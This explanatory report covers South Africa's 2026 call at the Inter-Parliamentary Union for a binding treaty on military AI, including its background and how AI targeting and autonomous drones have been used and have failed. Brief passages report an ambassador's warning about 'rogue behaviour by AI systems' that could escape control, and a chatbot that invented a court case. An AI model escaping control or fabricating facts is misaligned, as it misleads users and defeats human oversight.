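# South Africa's call for a global treaty on military AI and autonomous weapons

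## What did South Africa call for in October 2026?

On Monday 5 October 2026, a delegation from South Africa's Parliament called for a treaty to regulate the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). The delegation was in Arusha, Tanzania, at the 153rd Assembly of the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments. Parliament reported that it called for a "legally binding international instrument", meaning an agreement that states must follow once they join. The delegation also wanted safeguards to keep AI-enabled systems within "meaningful human control", which roughly means that people understand, direct and can limit a weapon's use of force.

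Armed forces use AI to plan supplies, search surveillance footage and pick out possible targets. Some weapons, known as autonomous weapon systems, select and strike targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. States had discussed these systems in Geneva for years before South Africa's call without agreeing on a treaty, and a conference there in November 2026 again ended without a mandate to negotiate one.

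### The statement in Arusha

Most public information about the call comes from one press release, *South African (SA) Delegation Calls for Binding International Rules*, which the Parliament of South Africa issued from Cape Town on 8 October, three days after the event. The delegation raised the matter during discussions of the IPU's Standing Committee on Peace and International Security. Delegation member Doris Mpapane took part in a panel on how parliaments can uphold peace in a time of military AI.

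Mpapane is a senior figure in the African National Congress. According to her official profile, Parliament of South Africa's *Mrs Dorries Eunice Mpapane*, she entered the National Assembly in February 2010, served as the party's deputy chief whip from June 2013 to March 2026, and now chairs the committee that oversees the Presidency. She also sits on Parliament's intelligence committee and the IPU's peace committee. She is evidently the Doris Dlakude described in an older profile, Parliament of South Africa's *Ms Doris Eunice Dlakude*, since both have the same forenames and became deputy chief whip on the same day. If so, she already had IPU experience, since Parliament published an audio statement by Dlakude when the delegation proposed amendments at the IPU in March 2024.

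In Arusha, she based her case on the danger to civilians, warning that AI technologies are advancing fast and put civilians at significant risk without proper human oversight. She added that ongoing conflicts show that governance and accountability have to keep pace with the technology. In the passages on AI, the Parliament of South Africa named no particular conflict, weapon or incident to support this.

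She also asked for a multilateral and inclusive process for writing the rules, saying that "all countries, regardless of their technological capacities, have a stake." Presumably she meant that a country that builds no such systems may still have them used against it. Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies, a research group in Pretoria, applied the argument to Africa a few weeks later in allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Hassen wrote that drones already shape conflicts on the continent and that cluster munitions made elsewhere have done lasting harm to African civilians.

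Mpapane said parliaments can use their oversight role to scrutinise the procurement, development and deployment of AI-enabled military systems. They can do this without waiting for a treaty. Before the defence ministry buys a targeting program, for instance, a committee can ask what the supplier tested it on and who has to approve a strike. Once the armed forces are using the program, the committee can ask how often officers rejected its suggestions. Members need to know enough about AI to ask such questions, and Mpapane told her fellow parliamentarians that they "must strengthen their understanding" of its legal, ethical and policy implications.

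The release paraphrases the demand for a binding instrument and attributes it to the delegation as a whole, so the delegation's exact wording is unclear. Mpapane's quoted remarks on AI are softer, referring to "norms, safeguards and governance frameworks", which could be binding or voluntary. Her wording is no reason to doubt that the delegation asked for a treaty, since Parliament put that demand in the release's headline and first sentence.

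### From press release to headline

On 9 October, *SA calls for global treaty to regulate military AI and autonomous weapons* (Patel, 2026), published in the South African daily The Citizen, linked the call to wars that "increasingly rely on algorithms and autonomous technologies". Unlike the headline, Parliament's account of the AI discussion does not use the words "autonomous weapons". It refers to the military use of AI without singling out any type of weapon.

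The headline is defensible, because a treaty on all military AI would presumably cover autonomous weapons, and diplomats and campaigners popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate over those weapons. But the delegation asked for a wider treaty, which on its face would also cover software that doesn't fire weapons. A reader who sees only the headline may mistake the call for a contribution to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

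South Africa's October 2026 call, made in Arusha, covers more technology than the one it made in Luanda three years earlier, but specifies fewer obligations. The South African Parliament's account of the Arusha call gives no forum for negotiations, no deadline for finishing them and no system to ban. In Luanda, at the IPU's 147th Assembly, the South African delegation wanted an instrument that "unequivocally bans" autonomous weapons not under human control or supervision, according to Parliament's report at the time.

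As reported, the call did not name a forum for negotiating the treaty or list the systems it would ban. Such gaps are unsurprising in a panel discussion, but they leave it unclear whether a single opposed government could block the treaty and whether an army would have to give anything up. A government could support the call as reported and still oppose nearly every draft treaty now in circulation.

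### What the IPU can and cannot do

The IPU is separate from the United Nations (UN), although newspaper phrases such as "global treaty" suggest the UN. It dates from 1889, long before the UN, and describes itself as the world's first multilateral political organisation. In September 2026, according to the IPU (2026), it had 183 national parliaments and 15 regional parliamentary bodies, and it expected the parliament of Naoero, the Pacific state also known as Nauru, to join in Arusha. By November, the IPU gave its membership as 184 of the world's 189 national parliaments.

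The IPU's Assembly debates and adopts resolutions, but these do not bind any state. Perhaps for that reason, it can adopt them despite the objections of powerful countries. At the 152nd Assembly in April 2026, members adopted a resolution on peace after conflict even though Iran and Russia opposed the entire text and China entered a reservation on all of it (IPU, 2026). One such objection would have blocked a decision in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

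The IPU's programme for Arusha included no resolution on military AI. The two planned resolutions were on the rights of people with disabilities and on an emergency item. The Assembly may take up only one emergency item, so a delegation proposing military AI would have needed two-thirds of the votes cast and more votes than any rival proposal. The Assembly chose climate-related disasters in the Himalayan region and other vulnerable places. The peace committee's next resolution is also on another subject, maritime security and critical infrastructure in times of conflict, according to *第１５３回ＩＰＵ（列国議会同盟）会議* (2026), an account of the Assembly by Japan's House of Representatives, which attended.

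The treaty was also not South Africa's main message of the week. Thoko Didiza, the Speaker of the National Assembly, addressed the general debate on Tuesday 6 October. According to Parliament's report of the speech, published on allAfrica as *Implementation Is the Test of Democratic Commitments, Says Speaker At Ipu Assembly* (2026), she argued that many countries have enough laws but fail to carry them out. The report does not mention military AI. The IPU's president, Tulia Ackson, had put AI among the key issues for Arusha, but she mostly had other uses in mind. In an interview before the Assembly with Kayera (2026), *Tulia highlights AI on IPU agenda*, she talked about AI as an aid to lawmakers and about the court case that a chatbot had invented.

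The delegation did have a precedent to build on. In March 2024, IPU members from more than 140 countries approved a resolution on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons and AI (IPU, 2024). In the text, they conceded that a ban on research would be unrealistic because so much of it has civilian uses. Concern about these weapons was therefore already the common position among parliamentarians, and governments were harder to persuade.

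South African legislators, not ministers, made the call in Arusha. Under section 231 of South Africa's Constitution, the national executive negotiates and signs international agreements. Members of Parliament cannot table a draft or vote at the UN, and a speech at the Inter-Parliamentary Union does not commit the government to anything. However, most treaties bind South Africa only after both houses of Parliament have approved them. The delegation was therefore asking governments, including its own, to produce a treaty that Parliament might one day vote on.

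South Africa's government was also making a related demand. Two weeks before Arusha, Molobela (2026) reported in *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81* that Ambassador Mxolisi Sizo Nkosi, South Africa's permanent representative to the UN in New York, would raise the governance of AI at the General Assembly. Nkosi wanted a framework to guide "the operation, the development and the spread of AI". That subject is wider still because it includes civilian AI, and a "framework" need not be a treaty, so the two statements are not interchangeable.

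### One drone, three ways to use it

The scope of a treaty would depend on the difference between "military AI" and "autonomous weapons". For example, suppose an army wants to destroy enemy armoured vehicles with a small armed drone.

In the simplest arrangement, a pilot steers the drone by video link. The pilot sees a vehicle, judges that it belongs to the enemy, checks that no civilians are near, and fires. Software may keep the aircraft level in the wind, but a person finds the target and decides to strike it.

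Now the army adds a program that scans the video and draws a box around anything that resembles an armoured vehicle. The pilot chooses one of the boxes, or none. This is a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes targets or courses of action to a person, who then decides. The drone is still not an autonomous weapon, because nothing happens until the pilot acts. But how much the pilot really decides can vary. A pilot who has a minute to study the picture and a second source to check it against makes the decision, while one who has five seconds and a program that has been right all morning may do little more than click to approve.

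Finally, the army lets the drone carry out the attack itself. The crew enters a search area, a time limit and a description of the target, then launches the drone. It flies to the area and attacks an object that its software matches to the description. A drone that does this without a person looking at the object first is an autonomous weapon system. The crew has still chosen the place, the hours and the kind of target, but does not know at launch which vehicle the drone will hit or when. If the software misidentifies a farmer's tractor as an armoured vehicle, no one is in a position to notice in time to stop the attack.

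The same aircraft could fly all three missions, with little more than a change of software between them.

Military AI covers more than this. IPU's *Regulating Military AI* (2025), a background note for an online seminar, lists logistical planning, troop deployment, reconnaissance and target identification among the stages of military operations into which armed forces are building AI, so even a program that schedules fuel trucks is military AI. The delegation asked for a treaty on military AI, which could cover that program and the one that draws the boxes, as well as the drone that attacks by itself. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would cover only the drone.

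Meaningful human control is the hardest of these terms to define. Everyone would agree that a pilot who steers a drone and fires its weapons has it. If the drone attacks by itself, one could argue that a crew keeps enough control by setting a small area and a short time limit, or insist that a person approve every target. States dispute the wording, and a treaty would have to settle it. In its 2025 note, the IPU called the question unresolved and existing approaches superficial. The basic vocabulary also needs work, and the UN's disarmament office held a webinar on it in May 2026. *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (Richard, 2026) summarises that webinar.

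The delegation stretched the phrase by applying it to "AI-enabled systems" in general. People can say at least roughly what it would mean for a person to control a weapon's use of force, but it is much less clear what the phrase would require for the fuel-truck program, where a mistake leaves a unit stranded and any harm comes later and less directly.

### Binding rules, and the places where states make them

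A treaty binds only the states that join it, and a member state that violates it breaks the law even if no one enforces it. Declarations, voluntary principles and most UN resolutions are non-binding, so a government that ignores them may lose some standing but violates no legal duty. Governments can usually agree on non-binding texts faster than on treaties, but they can also abandon them more easily.

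International humanitarian law, or the laws of war, already sets binding rules for the use of every weapon, including those with AI. It limits whom and what armed forces may attack and how. In an April 2026 statement to the IPU, published as *Nurturing Hope* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross called it "the legal line against barbarism". But states have no treaty written specifically for military AI.

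States discuss military AI and autonomous weapons in several forums, including the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and international security. All UN members sit on the committee and it decides by majority vote, so a few opposed states cannot block a resolution, but the resolution is not binding on them.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its members can add protocols on particular weapons, such as the one that prohibits lasers designed to blind. The convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, and members could turn those discussions into a binding protocol. But the CCW operates by consensus, so any one state can block a decision.

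International talks on military AI beyond autonomous weapons are newer and less developed. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the first meeting on the subject under UN auspices, an "informal exchange" in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, which the General Assembly had proposed in a December 2025 resolution. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) judged that many of the conversations about AI and international security were still exploratory.

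The Arusha call did not name a forum for negotiating the treaty. The IPU's 2025 note had pointed parliamentarians towards the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has an expert group on autonomous weapons and gives every member a veto. But the delegation asked for binding rules on the military use of AI as a whole, and states at the UN had not gone beyond informal exchanges on that subject.

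## What lies behind South Africa's position?

South African legislators had pressed for limits on autonomous weapons at the IPU twice before Arusha, in October 2023 and March 2024. Over the same period, South African diplomats argued more cautiously at the United Nations. Both wanted binding rules, but the diplomats preferred to negotiate them in a forum where any one government could block the result.

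### A ban, and a forum that could block it

Annelie Lotriet, a member of the Democratic Alliance, then the main opposition party, spoke for the delegation in Luanda in October 2023. Parliament of South Africa reported that she asked for a ban on the development, production and deployment of autonomous weapons "not under human control or supervision". She said the ban should leave no loopholes and hold violators accountable. She also hoped that parliamentarians could rally other countries to adopt "similar legislation". Mpapane belongs to the African National Congress, so the demand for a treaty has had support from both sides of South African politics.

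The Luanda ban was narrower than it sounds, because a government could claim that almost any system it was likely to buy was supervised. For example, one officer might watch the video feeds of twenty drones that search for armoured vehicles by themselves, and be able to call any of them off. The officer supervises all twenty, at least on paper, even with only a few seconds to spend on each.

In early November 2023, the UN's First Committee voted 164 to five, with eight abstentions, for an Austrian resolution asking the UN Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons, according to Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons*. South Africa took part in the vote and neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, but it argued that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) was the right forum for the subject.

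That preference is hard to reconcile with a demand for an unequivocal ban, since any CCW member that wanted to keep such weapons could veto it. Egypt complained in the same debate that the CCW had produced no tangible results. The usual argument for staying in the CCW is that the major military powers are members, and a treaty without them would not bind the best-equipped armies.

South Africa's choice of the CCW as a forum is weak evidence of how much it wanted a treaty, because states that disagreed about a treaty also supported that forum. China, South Korea, Australia and Pakistan favoured the CCW too, and Russia and the United States opposed any parallel process that would undermine it. Of these states, Pakistan has long campaigned for a ban, while Russia voted against even collecting views.

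### From "ban" to "regulate"

At the IPU's next assembly, in Geneva in March 2024, the delegation proposed amending a draft resolution to include a prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons "targeting humans directly" (Parliament of South Africa, 2024). This criterion concerned what the weapon attacked, whereas the one used in Luanda had been whether a person controlled or supervised it.

The two tests would ban different weapons. The Luanda wording would ban a drone that finds and attacks radar stations with nobody watching, but not a sentry gun that fires at people by itself while an operator watches. Of the two, the Geneva amendment would ban only the sentry gun. A treaty could use both tests, and a government that wanted the broadest possible ban would ask for both.

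The Geneva amendments also implied that some autonomous weapons would remain in use. The delegation wanted governments to adopt data-protection rules for developing and using such weapons, and parliaments to set up ways to investigate, prosecute and punish violations. A total ban would make the data-protection rules unnecessary. The amendments follow what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest.

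Parliament published its account the day before the committee was due to consider the amendments, so the account cannot show whether the resolution that IPU members approved kept the South African prohibition. The Luanda ban on development could be compatible with that resolution's concession on research, but only if negotiators distinguished researching software that recognises vehicles from developing a weapon that uses it.

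By October 2026, the delegation was asking for a treaty to "regulate" military AI. "Regulate" is weaker than "ban" but compatible with it, because a treaty can regulate a technology by forbidding some uses and limiting others. Such a treaty could include everything Lotriet asked for, or much less. A government that wanted only better operator training could also say it favoured regulation.

The wider subject explains some of the change, since no one could sensibly ban all military AI, which includes things like fuel-truck software. But the delegation could have called for regulation of military AI and a ban on particular weapons in the same statement.

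### The diplomats move more slowly

South Africa made its clearest national statement at the UN a year before Arusha. On 23 October, South Africa (2025) told the First Committee that a draft by the chair of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts was "a good basis to advance discussions". The Netherlands, which chaired the group, had been revising this "rolling text" since 2024 in response to states' comments. South Africa did not want to "rush through the process", but it warned that states risked "perpetually falling behind" if they did not address new technology swiftly.

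South Africa also described the group's task in a way that suited its own aims, saying the group was drafting elements that would serve as a basis for negotiating a legally binding instrument. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) shows that the actual mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which leaves room for a voluntary declaration. States that opposed a treaty could therefore take part in the drafting without conceding anything.

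Some governments were readier to negotiate than South Africa. In September 2025, Brazil read out a joint statement for 42 countries that called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations and said they were "ready to move ahead". A month later, South Africa used milder wording, endorsing the draft as a way to advance discussions.

The African members of the CCW closed most of that gap in 2026. They declared support for a binding instrument in March, according to Automated Decision Research. At the expert group's last session, which ended on 4 September, they called the text "a sufficient foundation for negotiations". South Africa probably shares this position, since it is a party to the CCW and all five of its protocols and had associated itself with the African Group's statements at the First Committee in 2025. However, a joint statement is weaker evidence of a government's views than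 one it makes alone.

South Africa's record puts it on the same side as the 98 states counted in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The campaign coalition's count is from the midpoint of the CCW's November 2026 conference.

Ambassador Nkosi's call in September 2026 had a different motive. He wanted the General Assembly to issue a statement committing countries to develop a framework for governing AI, and he warned that AI itself could escape control. He told Molobela that technology companies had asked for slower development because of "uncontrolled models" and "some rogue behaviour by AI systems". Two weeks later, Mpapane was worried about what armed forces would do to civilians with AI, whether it worked as intended or failed in ordinary ways.

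Between 2023 and 2026, South Africans asked for rules on autonomous weapons, on military AI and on AI in general. These requests came from different people in different forums, so they do not show that a single policy kept expanding. The position on autonomous weapons changed less. Both legislators and diplomats wanted binding rules grounded in humanitarian law and human rights.

### Small arms and nuclear weapons come first

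Autonomous weapons are a minor item in South Africa's disarmament diplomacy. In the October 2025 statement, South Africa began with small arms, which it called the "weapons of choice" for fuelling conflict and crime. It then covered landmines, cluster munitions, ammunition stocks and the Arms Trade Treaty, whose 2026 conference it was to preside over. Four days later, in a statement mostly about cybersecurity, South Africa (2025) mentioned AI once, in a list of technologies that people might misuse.

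It makes sense for an African government to put rifles and ammunition first. They kill people on the continent every day, so a diplomat with a few minutes to speak will start with them. But this order also means that a panel contribution in Arusha should not be mistaken for a national campaign.

South Africa's best-known disarmament credential is that its apartheid government dismantled the small nuclear arsenal it had built in secret. Foreign minister Ronald Lamola drew on that history in a February 2026 speech to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva. He asked why other states insist that they need nuclear weapons if South Africa could give up its own "despite uncertainties" (Lamola, 2026, *2026 High-Level Segment of the Conference on Disarmament*). The speech dealt almost entirely with nuclear weapons. It mentioned "emerging technologies" in a single phrase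 and did not mention autonomous weapons.

South Africa's dismantling of its nuclear weapons gives it some moral authority when it asks others for restraint, but the example has limits as a model for autonomous weapons. South Africa acted alone and had only a handful of bombs, which it could count and take apart. A government that gives up autonomous targeting software can keep the drone and may still have a copy of the software.

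Lamola's speech reveals more about the choice of forum. He complained that a lack of political will had paralysed the Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus, for more than thirty years. He praised the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which willing states negotiated in 2017 while the nuclear powers stayed away. South Africa was to preside over that treaty's first review conference later in 2026.

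South Africa has therefore backed a nuclear weapons treaty without the main weapon-holders, while preferring to negotiate on autonomous weapons in the CCW, where the main weapon-holders have a veto. Both positions could be defended in 2025, because nuclear talks had been stuck for decades, whereas the CCW had an active expert group, a draft and a deadline. That defence is weaker after the November 2026 conference.

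### The gun at Lohatla

Writers on autonomous weapons often cite a South African accident as an early case of a robot weapon killing people. It happened on 12 October 2007 at the army's Combat Training Centre at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The weapon was an Oerlikon GDF Mk V, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun that a fire-control computer can aim.

Defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota described the accident to the National Assembly a few days later. An air defence battery had lined up eight guns twenty metres apart and was firing live ammunition for the first time in the exercise, at ground targets 1.5 to 2 kilometres away. According to Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, the crews had set the guns to manual mode, in which they sight the gun on its target and then clamp the barrel in place. In "electric" mode, the barrel moves freely within limits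 that a computer enforces.

The gun at the right-hand end of the line jammed. Technicians repaired it while the other guns kept firing, which Lekota called a normal drill. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired a burst along the line of crews. The shells killed nine soldiers and injured 15.

Accounts differ even on basic details. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reported that Lekota told legislators the gun fired 15 to 20 rounds in one-eighth of a second. That cannot be right, because each barrel of this gun fires about 550 rounds a minute, or roughly nine a second, so a burst of that size would take around two seconds. A later report said the burst did last two seconds but consisted of only eight shells. In either case, the crews had almost no time to react.

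A board of inquiry under retired Major General Johan Jooste traced the accident to a mechanical failure. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported from the minister's press conference that the link had broken between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun from side to side. The lever appears to choose between turning the gun by hand and by motor. With the link broken, the lever's position might no longer have matched what the gearbox was doing, which would help explain how a gun on manual could swing so violently.

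The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa about this or explained how to correct the problem. The board wanted the guns redesigned for safer handling and tested again before the army accepted them back.

*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported that the army and the police had both ruled out software and negligence as causes. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on air defence upgrades in the 1990s, disagreed about negligence. He said the available information suggested that the gun's end-stops were missing. End-stops are physical blocks that keep a gun from turning outside a set arc, and Young said that on this gun they would also have disconnected the electrical and hydraulic systems.

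Before the board reported, Young told ITWeb that he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times during trials, once knocking down two steel poles that a crew had put up to restrain it. He also said he had heard that Oerlikon warned against fully automatic control of the gun, and that South Africa automated it anyway, without the company's help because of an arms embargo. Neither his account of the trials nor this secondhand claim shows that software turned the gun at Lohatla.

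His point about the end-stops is harder to dismiss, because it is compatible with the board's finding. A broken pin can explain why the gun began to turn, but not why nothing stopped it before it pointed at the other crews, particularly if its own crew had clamped the barrel as Lekota described.

The full report might have settled this, but the defence ministry resisted publishing it. Officials discussed it with the families in January 2008, and Lekota's spokesperson said full publication was unlikely, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). The opposition Freedom Front Plus was still demanding the report under a later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu. According to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, officials replied that the chief of the defence force would brief Sisulu in person if she asked, because the matter was sensitive.

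According to the official account, Lohatla was not an autonomous-weapon accident. People had chosen the targets and set the gun to manual, and no program selected the soldiers it hit. Even if software had turned the gun, the fault would have been a runaway motor, not a weapon choosing the wrong target. Working end-stops might have saved lives, but a rule requiring human approval for each attack would not have, since the crew had already decided to fire.

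The Lohatla accident is more useful as a test of accountability. In 2024, South Africa's Parliament wanted every country to have effective ways to investigate and punish violations involving weapons with autonomous functions. Yet legislators struggled to get the full inquiry report on Lohatla from the defence ministry, even though the gun was a far simpler machine and its victims were South African soldiers. An accident involving a classified targeting program would be harder to investigate, and the victims might be foreigners with no representative in Parliament.

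### Arms makers and missing rules at home

A strict treaty could cost South African companies some business. The UN arms embargo of 1977 pushed the apartheid government to make weapons at home, and much of that industry remained after apartheid ended. State-owned Denel makes missiles and the Seeker family of surveillance drones. Milkor, a private company, builds a large drone that can carry weapons. In 2021, the Paramount Group announced the N-Raven, a small attack drone designed to fly in swarms.

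These products are not necessarily autonomous weapons, because drones can fly in formation by themselves while a person picks every target. That is harder with swarms, since one operator cannot study the video from dozens of aircraft at once. A manufacturer that sells swarms also has a commercial reason to let software choose more of the targets. A treaty that required a person to approve each target would affect such a company.

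South Africa's armed forces have less to lose from limits on military AI than those of the United States or China, because they are unlikely to field advanced autonomous weapons soon. The country spends under 1% of its national income on defence and has struggled to keep its existing aircraft and ships in service. Its military AI work is modest and looks more like research than weapons procurement. The Military Academy in Saldanha, for example, has had a defence AI research unit since 2024. Having less to lose doesn't make South Africa's support for limits insincere.

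South Africa already has laws it could build on. A 2002 act requires arms exporters to get permits from a committee of ministers, and a 2008 act wrote restrictions from the CCW into domestic law. The country appears to have no law specifically on autonomous weapons. Parliament could pass one before any treaty exists, for example by banning local companies from making weapons that attack people without human approval. If it had already done so, Lotriet could have cited a South African law when appealing in Luanda for "similar legislation" elsewhere.

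Civilian AI policy is also unfinished. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in November 2026, seven weeks after the Arusha panel, officials redrafting the national AI policy told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it. The legislators were considering a dedicated AI act. The delay does not contradict the call for a treaty, since a civilian policy might not cover weapons, but it does weaken Mpapane's account in Arusha of parliamentary oversight. Military programs are usually more secret than a draft policy from the communications department, so Parliament may find them even harder to oversee.

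South Africa's domestic record is consistent with its call for a treaty but adds little support to it. The country gave up nuclear weapons, wrote earlier weapons restrictions into law and has no known autonomous weapons programme that would make its position hypocritical. But it has not yet applied to its own arms makers any of the limits on autonomous weapons that it wants other countries to accept.

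## How are AI and autonomous weapons used in today's wars, and how do they fail?

In the wars of 2025 and 2026, software mostly helped people find and hit targets. It searched drone video, proposed targets to commanders and, on some drones, steered the last part of an attack after a pilot had picked the target. Weapons that select targets without a human are much rarer. The best-documented case is a Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and even there investigators know more about the drones' capabilities than about how they operated in the attack.

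### The steps of a strike

Soldiers call the steps of an attack a "kill chain". Armies divide it differently, but a person or machine has to find an object, identify it, decide whether to hit it, attack it and assess the result.

Militaries use software mostly at the start of an attack, when they are looking for targets. A reconnaissance drone sends back hours of video, nearly all of it showing empty fields, and image-recognition software marks the frames that seem to show a vehicle or a soldier. Developers train this software on pictures that people have labelled. According to *What is the kill chain*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, Ukraine gives its developers 5 million labelled frames from military missions, and a program trained on them processes more than 100,000 video streams a month. The ministry says the program recognises 70% of enemy equipment in real time, but doesn't say how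 often it marks something that isn't enemy equipment.

Identifying the object is harder, because the shape of a vehicle does not reveal who is inside. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an October 2019 raid by US special forces on the Islamic State leader's compound in Barisha, Syria. Software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, correctly detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

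The decision to strike includes choosing a weapon and estimating how many civilians it would harm. Programs can rank the targets and suggest weapons. During the attack, a pilot may steer the weapon all the way to the target, software may take over near the end, or the weapon may fly to coordinates fixed in advance. Afterwards, someone has to check what the strike destroyed and whom it killed, and decide whether to strike again. The Ukrainian ministry names uses for software at every stage up to the choice of weapon, but none for checking the result.

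### Piloted drones in Sudan

Drones killed over 1,630 civilians in Sudan between January and October 2026, according to UN Human Rights Office figures that allAfrica published. Over one weekend, drone attacks reportedly killed at least 19 people in Darfur and North Kordofan, ten of them children. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) cites a newspaper report in which a Sudanese official put the toll of a single attack at more than 150. These death counts are probably incomplete because independent observers have little access to the war zone.

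Both sides in Sudan's war fly imported drones. The army mainly uses Turkish and Iranian models, and the rival Rapid Support Forces Chinese ones. Crews normally control these aircraft remotely and fire while watching a video feed. No public evidence shows that software chose the targets in Sudan, and Hassen acknowledged in the allAfrica analysis that there was no such evidence for the African cases she cited. Deen nonetheless counts drones in African civil wars among autonomous weapons at the start of the article. If a person picked the target each time, a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not have covered any of these deaths.

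### Software that steers the last stretch

In Ukraine, radio jamming has pushed both armies towards more autonomous drones. A small attack drone uses radio to send video to its pilot and receive steering commands. A jammer near the target drowns out these signals, so the picture breaks up and the drone misses. This often happens in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is low and the link is already weak.

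With last-stage guidance, the pilot finds the target and selects it on the screen while the link still works. Software then keeps the camera fixed on the target and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails. Because a person has chosen the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon as most treaty proposals define it. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that this was the only way armed forces had used machine vision on a large scale.

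Kateryna Bondar (2025) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that such guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial, but even half that improvement would explain why both armies want the software.

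The line between guiding a weapon and choosing its target can be unclear in practice. A Ukrainian user told Radio Svoboda (2026) that the software can mark a target with a square from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it.

Jamming is also a weaker argument for full autonomy than it seems. Both armies fly drones that trail a thin glass fibre to carry video and commands. Radio jammers can't affect the fibre, so the pilot stays in control to the end. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it doesn't suit every mission, but it shows that an army can resist jamming without handing the choice of target to software.

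### The drone at the petrol station

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap winged drone, killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It flew in a group of about six. The New York Times investigated the attack with Ukrainian officials and drone experts, and Meduza summarised the findings. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting. They carried small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell these computers in Russia, but resale markets supply them, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026).

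Ukrainian investigators think an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station. The drone stays on course by comparing the ground below with stored images. As it gets close, its software looks for something it has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank, and steers the drone into it. The drone is an autonomous weapon system because the software, not the operator, selects the object to hit.

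The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody controlled the final approach. They do not show that software chose the target, because a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without a pilot. The claim that software chose it depends on the drone's code, which Ukrainian experts examined and said contained the kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack. Ukraine has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The Times reporters saw Nvidia modules in the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone used in the fatal attack.

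That drone may have crashed before reaching its target. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), it hit a wall on its way to the petrol station, and the debris killed the three civilians. If so, the software did not select the people who died. The attack is good evidence that Russia is using weapons built to select targets, but it reveals little about how well they do so.

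Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said the country's forces were also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, with no reported deaths so far. His account is hard to reconcile with the defence ministry's assurance that the final decision to engage "remains with a human".

The evidence is weaker for an older case in Africa. In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's government had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of the drones had picked a target by itself or killed anyone.

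### Software that proposes targets

Far more people have probably died in strikes that began with decision-support software. In its 2026 war with Iran, the United States used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite, drone and radar data with intelligence reports. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), an opinion article, cites Reuters in saying that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

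O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. That is about one every 86 seconds. Planners had presumably prepared many of these targets long before, and many teams worked in parallel, so the pace alone is not enough to tell how long anyone spent on a single target.

One target on that first day was an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 182 dead. The head of US Central Command said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. US intelligence had listed the site as an Iranian naval base.

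The Pentagon has not published the inquiry, so its findings are known only through leaks. According to a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), Bloomberg reported that investigators blamed outdated intelligence, late satellite imagery and excessive trust in AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. CNN's sources gave a different emphasis, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Three sources told CNN that the target-development platform contained alerts to recheck the old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency".

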